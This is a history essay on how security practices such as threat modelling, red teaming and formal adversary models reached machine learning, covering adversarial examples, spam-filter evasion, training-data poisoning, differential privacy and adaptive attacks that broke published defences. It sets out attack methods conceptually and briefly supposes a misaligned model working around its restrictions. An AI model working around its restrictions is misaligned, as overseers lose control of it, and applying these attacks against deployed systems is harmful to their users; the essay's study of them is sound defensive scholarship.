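# Why computer security practices spread slowly into machine learning safety

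## What computer security had learned before machine learning needed it

Computer security protects computers, programs and data against people who try to abuse them. In machine learning, engineers produce a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The two fields developed largely separately. Between the early 1970s and the early 2000s, security specialists learned to describe attackers precisely, to attack their own systems before anyone else did, to distrust components from elsewhere and to handle reports of flaws. Machine learning researchers needed all of these practices once their models had users with a reason to fool them. They adopted them late and unevenly, and often changed them. Whether "late" is fair depends partly on how long security specialists took to make the same progress.

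### Trained models and average performance

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. To build one that detects violent images, engineers collect pictures that people have labelled violent or harmless, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers until the program's outputs mostly agree with the labels, without anyone writing down what violence looks like. The language models behind chatbots are trained in a similar way, with the next piece of a text as the "label".

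To find out how well a model works, engineers hold out some of the labelled examples, train on the rest, and count how often the model gets the held-out examples right. If it classifies 9,900 of 10,000 held-out pictures correctly, its accuracy is 99%. That average predicts performance after release only if the new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, in roughly the same proportions.

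An attacker breaks the condition on purpose. Ordinary users of the 99% model run into a mistake about once in a hundred pictures, but someone who wants to post a violent picture can search for a mistake and, after finding one, use it every time. Such a mistake nearly always exists. According to *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, a model learns only an approximation of the boundary its makers intended, and the attacker searches the gap between the two. The attacker usually starts with an input x that the model handles correctly and looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) = o, where f is the model and o is the answer the attacker wants. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Spammers used a crude version of this method when they misspelled words to get past early spam filters.

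Researchers who measure progress on shared test sets can easily overlook that attackers adapt. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which draws on a security review of machine learning systems with millions of users, points out that a high benchmark score relies on the assumption that an attacker's abilities never change. In one attack it cites, researchers made a self-driving car stop or veer out of its lane by projecting images of stop signs and pedestrians onto and around a road, with no delicate alteration of pixels. Retraining on such projections often fixes that fault, but the attacker then tries something else.

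### Safety and security

Security means protecting against deliberate attack. Machine learning safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

Computing has long distinguished accidents from attacks. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, examined the US Air Force's shared computers, on which many people ran programs at once. Anderson found that these machines offered limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones, although they could seem secure because they already had to shield users from one another's faulty programs. A hostile user keeps trying until he finds a weakness that most faulty programs would never hit by chance.

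Computer security and machine learning safety overlap where a person causes harm on purpose. If someone tricks a chatbot into giving instructions that its safeguards should block (a jailbreak), or tampers with training data so that a car misreads road signs, specialists in both fields face the same problem. A car that misjudges a foggy road is a safety problem without an attacker, while the theft of an AI company's customer records is a security problem even though the model may be working perfectly. Misalignment is harder to classify. It involves no outside attacker, but a capable model that worked around its restrictions would call for some of the same defences, and researchers disagree about how far the comparison holds. Security specialists don't always limit themselves to deliberate harm either. In *The threats to our products*, the Microsoft engineers Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) defined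 a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on a system's resources.

### Five practices and their dates

Each of the five practices has an event that marks when security specialists began to treat it as part of their work, though none has a clear date of origin.

A formal adversary is a mathematical description of an attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. It lets a designer prove that a system withstands the attack or find out that it doesn't. Cryptographers adopted the idea in the early 1980s. In Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable*, a profile of Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, their colleague Mihir Bellare marvels that in 2,000 years of secret writing people had never seriously asked what it means to break a code. Goldwasser and Micali, then graduate students, answered the question in "Probabilistic Encryption", a paper that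 MIT News' *Goldwasser and Micali win Turing Award* dates to 1982. In their definition, an adversary receives two encrypted messages and is told what the two messages are. The encryption is secure if the adversary can do no better than a coin toss at working out which is which. The proof relies on a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable, such as factoring large numbers.

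Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, did something similar for conversations over a network. Their saboteur can obtain any message on the network, start conversations like any other user, and expect other users to start conversations in turn. These powers can defeat a plausible scheme without breaking any cipher. Suppose Alice sends Bob a secret, encrypted so that only Bob can read it, and Bob confirms receipt by sending the secret back, encrypted for whoever the envelope names as the sender. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name on the envelope with their own, and forwards it. Bob follows the rules and sends back the secret encrypted for the saboteur. Putting the sender's name inside the encryption fixes this flaw, but adding another layer of encryption to the repaired version creates a new one. Dolev and Yao wrote that their definition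 concerned "the worst-case possibility", whereas a held-out test measures the average case.

Threat modelling means writing down what a system protects, from whom, and what the attacker can see, change and spend. In a memo dated 1 April 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg asked every Microsoft product team to check its designs for six kinds of threat, abbreviated as STRIDE: spoofing a user's identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. People at Microsoft had modelled threats before, but according to *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008), the memo was the first document there to present threat modelling as a method.

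Red teaming means having a group play the attacker to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The US military had already tried it on single battalions and air wings, but it was Eligible Receiver, an exercise in June 1997, that made senior officials pay attention. *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) describes how twenty-five members of a National Security Agency team attacked the Defense Department's networks using only commercially available equipment and software. The planners had set aside two weeks, but the team penetrated the whole network in four days. On the first day, it got into the centre that would transmit the president's orders in wartime. Many computers had no password at all. At the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, the hardest target, a team member got the password by telephoning and claiming to be from the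 IT department. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, later asked a room of generals and colonels who was in charge of fixing the problem, and learned that nobody was.

Supply-chain security means checking the components, updates and tools that other people supply, since an attacker can reach a well-defended system through any of them. In 1972 Anderson described one such attack, in which the operators receive a rigged update that looks legitimate. Two years later an Air Force team showed that it worked. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* how they evaluated Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market, and planted a backdoor in the copy its developers worked on. The manufacturer, Honeywell, shipped the backdoor to the Pentagon. It was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have made it malicious. Nobody found it until about a year after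 the team published a report that hinted at it. The team also warned that an attacker could corrupt a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, so that it inserted a backdoor into everything it translated, including new copies of itself. Ken Thompson built such a compiler for an early version of Unix and described it in 1984. By then the US government's Orange Book, first issued in 1983, required the makers of systems in its top class to generate new versions from source with a strictly controlled compiler.

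Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed delay. Somebody has to receive the reports, and the United States set up a body to do so after the Morris worm, a self-copying program that hit about 6,000 computers in November 1988. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), two researchers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent 72 hours coordinating the response and did not want to repeat it. One of them, William Scherlis, proposed a standing team. Twelve days after the worm struck, a DARPA official and the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute reached an agreement, and on 13 December DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, whose coordination centre became known as CERT/CC. Its duties included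 acting as a focal point for the "identification and repair of security vulnerabilities". DARPA's announcement contained no rule on when to publish a flaw, so 1988 is a better starting date for the institution than for the full practice of coordinated disclosure.

### Microsoft's security push, 2002 to 2004

Most working programmers could ignore all this until a large vendor made it part of the job. In January 2002, almost three years after the STRIDE memo, Microsoft launched an initiative called Trustworthy Computing, and it stopped normal work in the Windows division for February and March to concentrate on security. Steve Lipner, one of the organisers, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the period was chaotic, and he called the company's threat modelling practices of the time "immature and pretty awful".

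*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what grew out of the push. In late 2002 and early 2003, Microsoft added a final review, in which a team from outside the product group judged whether the software was ready for customers. The company launched the Security Development Lifecycle in July 2004 (the date Lipner gives in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*), spreading the work of the push across the design, writing and testing of a program. By March 2005 the lifecycle was becoming compulsory for any software that handled personal data, connected to a network or went to organisations, while stand-alone games for very young children were exempt.

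Microsoft's security team ranked threat modelling as the most important part of the process. It valued penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into finished software, much less. If such a test found many bugs, the team concluded that earlier work had failed and repeated that work, because patching only the bugs found would leave the rest in place. Lipner and Howard reported that Microsoft had issued only one security bulletin for its new web server in two years, for a component that customers had to install separately. They were judging their own company's programme on small numbers, and they said it was too early to make conclusive claims.

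### How long software took

The history of the buffer overflow shows how long the delay was. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. If the program never checks that the data fits, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can make it overwrite something important or run as instructions. Anderson described a buffer overflow in 1972, in an operating system that moved data between its own memory and the user's without properly checking the addresses. A user could overwrite part of the system, insert code and "seize control of the machine".

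Thirty years later, Karger and Schell still called the buffer overflow one of the most common ways of breaking into a computer. Engineers had known remedies for much of that time. Multics had very few such flaws, partly because its hardware prevented data from being run as instructions and partly because its programming language, PL/I, required a maximum length for every piece of text and cut off any excess. Many later systems used the language C, which has no such rule. Designers also gave up the hardware protection for speed, according to *Buffer Overflows* (2015), a summary of a paper with "vulnerability of the decade" in its title. Careful programming was a poor substitute for these protections. The same summary describes lprm, a program that had a buffer overflow even after auditors had checked it for exactly that kind of mistake.

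Why it took so long is open to argument. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) treats the case as an example of the harm done by secrecy, and credits the defences eventually built into compilers and operating systems to a later, more open discussion by a writer known as Aleph One. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Anderson's report is marked as approved for public release. Some who could have acted saw no need to. Honeywell at first turned down an Air Force proposal to improve Multics because it considered the system secure enough already, and the developers of minicomputers and personal computers decided, wrongly in Karger and Schell's view, that single-user machines needed less protection. Cost was also a factor. Anderson noted that erasing memory after each job would stop users from reading one another's leftover data, but that most users were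 unwilling to pay for the extra computing time.

By this standard, ten years is not an especially long time for a practice to spread through machine learning. But the comparison makes machine learning look somewhat better than it should, because security specialists had to invent their practices and then persuade people to use them, while machine learning researchers could find most of them in print.

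### Four markers of adoption

Comparisons of adoption dates are unreliable if one writer dates a practice from the first paper and another from the first law. Four markers distinguish the stages of adoption, which were far apart for threat modelling of ordinary software. For the last stage, Shostack's *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* points to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and to US guidance on medical devices and government supply chains, though guidance is less binding than an act.

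| Marker | What counts | Threat modelling for ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | Someone sets the practice out as a method that others could follow | 1999, the STRIDE memo |
| Published guidance or tools | Outsiders can learn it without knowing the people who devised it | 2001, the first of several books by Microsoft staff |
| Routine expectation | A team that leaves it out has to explain why | 2004, at Microsoft |
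| Legal or contractual requirement | A team that leaves it out breaks a law or a contract | 2020s |

The markers show whether people use a practice, not whether they use it well. When Shostack joined Microsoft in June 2006, two years after the company had made threat modelling part of its standard process, one of his managers told him that it wasn't working and that he should fix it.

The stages can also occur out of order. In the 1970s, the Pentagon's contract for Multics required Honeywell to hand over the source code so that the Pentagon could rebuild the system and rule out some kinds of tampering. Hardly any other buyer at the time would have thought to ask for this kind of supply-chain security.

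## Attackers in the mathematics of machine learning

Spammers were opponents that machine learning researchers could not ignore. By 2003 many people relied on Bayesian filters, which learn from old mail how strongly each word points to spam and add up the evidence in each new message. Paul Graham, a programmer who had promoted these filters, wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spammers could get past one only by adding innocent words or using fewer suspicious ones. Spammers were trying both, but Graham's filtering rate was still over 99.7%.

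A few months later John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, explained at the MIT Spam Conference how to choose the innocent words. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. Whenever a copy got through his filter, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned the words that helped messages get past the first.

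*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this contest as a mathematical game. The spammer loses some utility with every change to a message and gains some if the message gets through. The spammer looks for the changes that get the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. The filter's designer works out those changes in advance and trains the filter to account for them. In the paper's spam experiments, this filter could do far better than an ordinary one. But each player had to know everything about the other, including how much utility the spammer lost with each change and the filter's trained model. Computing a full equilibrium was also infeasible, so the paper mostly studied a single move by each side.

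In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any other message to see whether it gets through. The target is a linear filter, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The attacker turns the blocked message into the accepted one a feature at a time until the filter's decision changes, which shows that the last feature changed affects the decision. Further queries show how much the other features matter relative to that one. If the features are words that are present or absent, and every change counts equally, the method always finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries is polynomial,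 meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. Cryptographers limit their attackers in much the same way, but they hope to prove that such an attacker fails, whereas Lowd and Meek proved that theirs succeeds.

### A taxonomy of attacks

Evading a finished filter is only one way to attack a model. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted the possibilities along three lines. A causative attack interferes with training, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the result. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that people stop using the system. Finally, an attack can be targeted at particular cases or indiscriminate, where any success will do. The first two distinctions give four combinations:

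| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Teach an intrusion detector to accept a known exploit | Teach a spam filter to block ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | Find words that carry spam past the filter | Find legitimate traffic that the detector rejects |

Members of the same Berkeley group soon carried out one of the causative attacks. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make a filter called SpamBayes useless. An attacker could also stop a victim from receiving a specific email.

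Learning theory already had some formal attackers. As Barreno and colleagues pointed out, Kearns and Li had proved how much malicious training data a learner can tolerate. For instance, a learner can in general keep its error rate below 10% only if the attacker controls less than about 9% of the examples. Barreno's group added a bound for a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of normal traffic and flags anything outside. The detector keeps retraining on whatever it has accepted, so an attacker can place points at the edge and drag the sphere towards a chosen target. If the detector starts with N normal points, moving the sphere's centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points, where e is about 2.718. This is about 1.7 times N for one radius and 19 times N for three. No strategy within the model can beat the bound, which is the kind of result cryptographers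 look for. However, the detector was deliberately naive so that it could be analysed exactly.

### One discovery made twice

Most early evasion attacks were aimed at linear models, and some specialists hoped that more complex models would resist them. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field by Biggio and Roli, describes a detector of malicious PDF files whose designers tried the most aggressive evasion they could think of. Only 0.025% of the malicious files got past the detector. The designers credited the model's nonlinearity, but their attack was suited to linear models, so the result was little evidence that the detector would resist a better attack.

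In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) first specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Their attacker then followed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the model's score fastest. They tested this on malicious PDFs. Removing an object from a PDF can easily corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add objects. Against a linear model, adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade detection. An attacker who couldn't see the model trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target, and did almost as well. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their scores were almost flat for most malicious files and the attacker had no slope to follow. The attack worked on them too once the researchers also made each file more like typical legitimate ones.

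In December 2013 a group mostly from Google and New York University came upon the same weakness while studying how neural networks represent images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, the group expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. A leading image classifier labelled a series of altered pictures as ostriches. The altered inputs could also fool other networks. In one test on handwritten digits, changes made for one network and slightly enlarged raised the error rate of a second network to 43%, even though the second had been trained on entirely different examples. Random noise of the same size raised it to only 2.7%.

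None of the 13 works that Szegedy and colleagues cited came from the research on spam and malware, and neither did any of the works cited a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy's group with the first observation of such perturbations.

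That credit is partly fair. Biggio's group had altered images of digits, but visibly, and nobody had shown that invisible changes could defeat the large image classifiers that were then transforming the field. Earlier work had already shown that small edits can fool linear models, that gradients find good attacks, and that an attack built on a substitute model can work on the real target. Biggio and Roli, who object to 2014 as the field's starting date, have their own claim to priority to defend, but the publication record supports them.

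The older work was not hard to find. NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on adversarial environments in 2007. The journal *Machine Learning* published a longer version of Barreno's taxonomy in 2010, and in 2011 Huang, Joseph and colleagues called the subject "an emerging field of study" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In 2012 another leading conference accepted *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on corrupting the training data of a popular kind of model. A likelier explanation is that the two groups had different questions. Spam researchers asked what an opponent would do, while Szegedy's group asked what a network had learned and so had little reason to read research on spam.

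Deep learning researchers lost time because they missed the older work. They reinvented iterative gradient attacks, and at least one of their early defences was broken using substitute models of the kind Biggio's group had used in 2013. The problem they inherited also concerned the stability of networks rather than an opponent, so they started with a much less detailed description of the attacker.

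### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets that ordinary testing almost never finds. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation that applies even to linear models.

Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and blocks a picture as violent if its total score is above zero. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.1. Lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative weight reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per input. Over 1,000 inputs the score falls by 1.0, so a violent picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer blocks it.

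In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change allowed to any one input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, changes of 0.001 would be enough. Random changes move the score far less because they mostly cancel out. If the attacker in the example chose the direction of each change by flipping a coin, the score would typically move by about 0.03. This is why a model can handle noisy pictures well and still fail against an attacker who knows which direction to change each input.

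Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build neural networks, though nonlinear, to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. As evidence, they altered digits with a single step of this kind along the gradient, and one network misclassified 89.4% of them. Mixing such examples into its training lowered the figure to 17.9%, while training on random noise instead hardly helped. They acknowledged that the linear account doesn't explain everything, but it made attacks fast enough to compute during training.

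### Two ways to limit an attacker

In cryptography, the definition of security covers every attacker within a resource limit. In Goldwasser and Micali's game, the attacker has to work out which of two known messages an encryption contains. The modern form of their requirement is that for every attacker A whose running time is polynomial in the key length k,

|Pr[A guesses correctly] − ½| ≤ μ(k)

Pr means probability, the upright bars mean the size of the difference, and μ(k) shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of k, so as keys get longer, the attacker soon has practically no advantage over a coin toss. The definition limits the attacker's computing time but allows any method.

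The best-known counterpart in deep learning is a training objective from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E(x,y)~D [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is bad. The model has adjustable parameters θ and receives an input x whose correct label is y. The attacker adds to x the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible (max), while keeping the size of the change, ‖δ‖, within the limit ε. In the version Mądry's group studied, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single component of x, as in the linear example. E is the average of this maximum loss over examples drawn from the source D, and the trainer picks the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible (min).

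Mądry and colleagues compared their attacker with the one used in cryptography. They limited theirs to methods that use gradients, arguing that nearly all practical optimisation in machine learning relies on them. Cryptographers can support their limit with a proof like Goldwasser and Micali's, but Mądry's group had no such proof and relied on experiments. To find the worst δ, they took repeated gradient steps from many random starting points, 100,000 for some images, and the results were always about equally bad for the model. They conjectured from this that other gradient methods would not do much better.

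Cryptography and machine learning also had very different standards of success. A cipher that failed on more than half of all messages would be worthless. Against the strongest attacks in tests by Mądry's group, the best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The group thought these were the first results of their kind and wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach".

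One reason for the gap is that the objective takes an expectation, E, over inputs. The attacker chooses the perturbation δ but not the input x, so the objective measures the model's average performance. A real attacker can often choose x as well, and needs only one image that works.

The limit on δ also leaves out attackers who can make large changes. A spammer can make changes that people notice, as long as the message still sells the product. The PDF attacker could add whole keywords freely but could not nudge every feature slightly in both directions. Biggio and colleagues wanted more than the smallest successful change, because a designer can block an attack that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold a little. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples must be minimal, and they recommend plotting how a model's accuracy falls as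 the attacker is allowed larger changes. The attacker in this objective never alters the training data, so the objective also leaves out half of Barreno's table.

Researchers had a practical reason to assume that attackers make only small changes to an input. A small enough change doesn't alter the correct answer, so a computer can score millions of attacks without a person checking each one. This makes the assumption convenient for benchmarks, whether or not real attackers work that way.

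### Differential privacy

In 2006, the year Barreno's group asked whether machine learning could be secure, theorists defined another kind of attacker, one who wants to learn about the people in a dataset. Cynthia Dwork first considered a direct analogue of Goldwasser and Micali's definition, under which a published statistic should reveal nothing about a person that an attacker could not have learned without it. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), she showed that no useful database can meet this standard. If an attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, publishing that average reveals Gross's height, even if Gross is not in the database.

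The definition that replaced it compares two worlds, one in which a person's record is in the data and one in which it isn't. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith (2006) set it out in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, and a follow-up the same year added the term δ. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

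Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

The symbols ε and δ have new meanings here. ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. These limits hold even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record. Suppose δ is zero and the attacker starts with even odds on whether someone's record is in the data. With ε = 1, the attacker can become at most 73% sure. With ε = 8, the maximum is 99.97%, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

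The 2006 work also showed how to meet the definition. One person can change a count by at most 1, so it is enough to add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 10, which is negligible for a city but too inaccurate for a hamlet. The ε values of separate releases add up, so two releases with ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 0.2.

Training a neural network involves thousands of such releases, because every adjustment of the parameters depends on the data. Abadi, Chu, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave a practical recipe, which became known as DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent):

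1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, showing how that example would change the parameters.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, so that no example can pull harder than the rest.
4. Add the gradients together, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Adjust the parameters, add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

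The Goodfellow in this list had also explained adversarial examples two years earlier. In that work he could report only how well a model did against the attacks he tried. The proof behind DP-SGD covers every attack on the finished model, including those not yet invented, if engineers implement the steps correctly.

Differential privacy probably spread further mainly because a company can choose ε, follow the steps and state a guarantee without having to guess what attackers will try next. But a proof is not enough by itself. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that a large image classifier would give the right answer on 49% of test pictures despite any change below a certain size, yet its method has been used far less outside research. Its guarantee covers only small changes, which are a minor part of what most companies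 fear, whereas differential privacy directly addresses attackers who try to extract personal records from a published model. Privacy also had legal backing. The US Census Bureau, which has a legal duty of confidentiality, used differential privacy for the 2020 census, although the law doesn't prescribe the method.

Google began collecting some statistics from its Chrome browser in this way in 2014, and Apple followed with data from its phones in 2016. In 2023 Google researchers reported that all the neural networks that predict the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard, had differential privacy guarantees and that future launches would require them. Differential privacy was therefore a routine expectation within one product, on the scale of adoption used for threat modelling. The US standards agency, NIST, published final guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees in 2025.

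Some of these guarantees are weak. For the census data used to draw electoral districts, the bureau set a total ε of 19.61, which on the worst-case reading rules out almost nothing. It chose a high ε because less noise meant more accurate counts, but users of the data still complained about errors for small places. In machine learning, the noise makes the model less accurate at its task. With ε = 8, Abadi's group reached 97% on handwritten digits, compared with 98.3% without privacy, but only 73% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 80%. The noise does the most damage to whatever a model has to learn from a few unusual examples, because the method is designed to hide the influence of such examples.

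DP-SGD reduces the performance of language models even more. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with DP-SGD and an ε of at most 2. Google estimated that it was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Few companies competing to build the most capable model would accept that loss. The privacy guarantee also applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than to each person, so VaultGemma could still learn a private fact that appeared in many sequences.

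## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Most defences for machine learning models lack a proof like the one behind DP-SGD, so researchers can only test them by attacking them. If every attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacks may have been weak.

Cryptographers have long agreed with Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. An army can change a key far more easily than a whole system. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A defender can keep random numbers secret if they are drawn afresh for every input, but not a fixed random vector added to every output,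 because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the vector by subtraction.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A fixed test set can't replace adaptive attacks, however large it is. Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. A collection of old attacks has a similar weakness, because their inventors tuned them to beat earlier defences.

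### Three rounds of re-testing

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly, and many researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on this approach, using attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six detectors did much worse than their designers believed even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. When the attacker knew everything, five provided no protection, three provided very little, and the other two helped only on simple datasets.

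One of the ten detectors was a network trained to put adversarial examples in a category of their own. It caught 98.5% of altered digits made by an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the defended network, treating the extra category as one more answer to avoid. The attack succeeded every time and had to alter the digits only about 10% more than before. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that an adaptive attacker could beat several weak defences together about as easily as one of them alone.

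The next round of re-tests showed why so many defences had looked strong. Gradient attacks need a slope to follow, as Biggio's group had found in 2013, and a defence can flatten the slope without making the model any more reliable. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the picture reaches the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to alter the picture, even though the change needed to fool the model may be no larger than before. An adaptive attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then tests the altered picture with the rounding in place.

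*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on broken or misleading gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defence's designers had set on the attacker. The other two defences trained the model on adversarial examples. A model trained with one of them, the min-max method of Mądry's group, still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, in line with what the method's designers had reported.

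Researchers responded to these results by testing more new defences against adaptive attacks. The share tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from the main conferences and got past all of them, finding that most gave no protection at all.

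The attacks used only well-known tools. In many cases, the designers had taken an attack that beat some earlier defence, run it unchanged and called it adaptive. One of the thirteen defences was deliberately built to mask gradients, two years after Athalye's group had shown how to get around such masking. Researchers were now expected to do adaptive testing, but, as with threat modelling at Microsoft, people could go through the steps without doing them well.

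Tramèr's group broke all thirteen defences it tested, but it picked them to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the whole field. The group did choose the defences before attacking them, and it reported every result. All but one of the design teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply. A more serious worry is that Carlini co-wrote all three re-tests, so the evidence so far comes from a small group of researchers.

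### A checklist and a standard attack

The 2019 guide, whose nine authors included Goodfellow and Mądry, ended in a checklist. Many of its items are sanity checks that need no knowledge of the defence:

- An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single step.
- An attack that uses gradients should nearly always do better than one that doesn't.
- A larger permitted change should make attacks more successful, and with a very large one the model should do no better than guessing.
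- The designers should release their code and the trained model. Athalye's group had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

The first item on the list is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. According to the guide, a useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest known defences fail a few.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even designers who tried to follow the guide could get the evaluation wrong. They offered a more mechanical test, AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with no settings to adjust and counts a picture as safe only if all four fail on it. Reporting each attack separately can overstate a model's accuracy. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the pictures, each result alone shows 50%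 accuracy, but the true accuracy under attack is zero.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but two models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Neither researcher had worked on the earlier re-tests, so their result largely answers the worry that such findings depended on a small group of people.

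AutoAttack became the basis of a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). A standard attack makes results comparable, but it also gives designers a fixed target. Tramèr's group insisted that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack only as a minimum, and the leaderboard's organisers asked outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticised the standard test as too harsh, objecting that simple detectors can spot nearly all the pictures AutoAttack produces. This objection is weak if the attacker can learn about the detector, as Carlini and Wagner had shown four years earlier. Work on automation has continued, and *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that screens models for masked gradients before attacking them.

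### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

In July 2024 Nicholas Carlini gave a short talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, to AI alignment researchers at the Vienna Alignment Workshop. He said that researchers had written about 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years but had made very limited progress.

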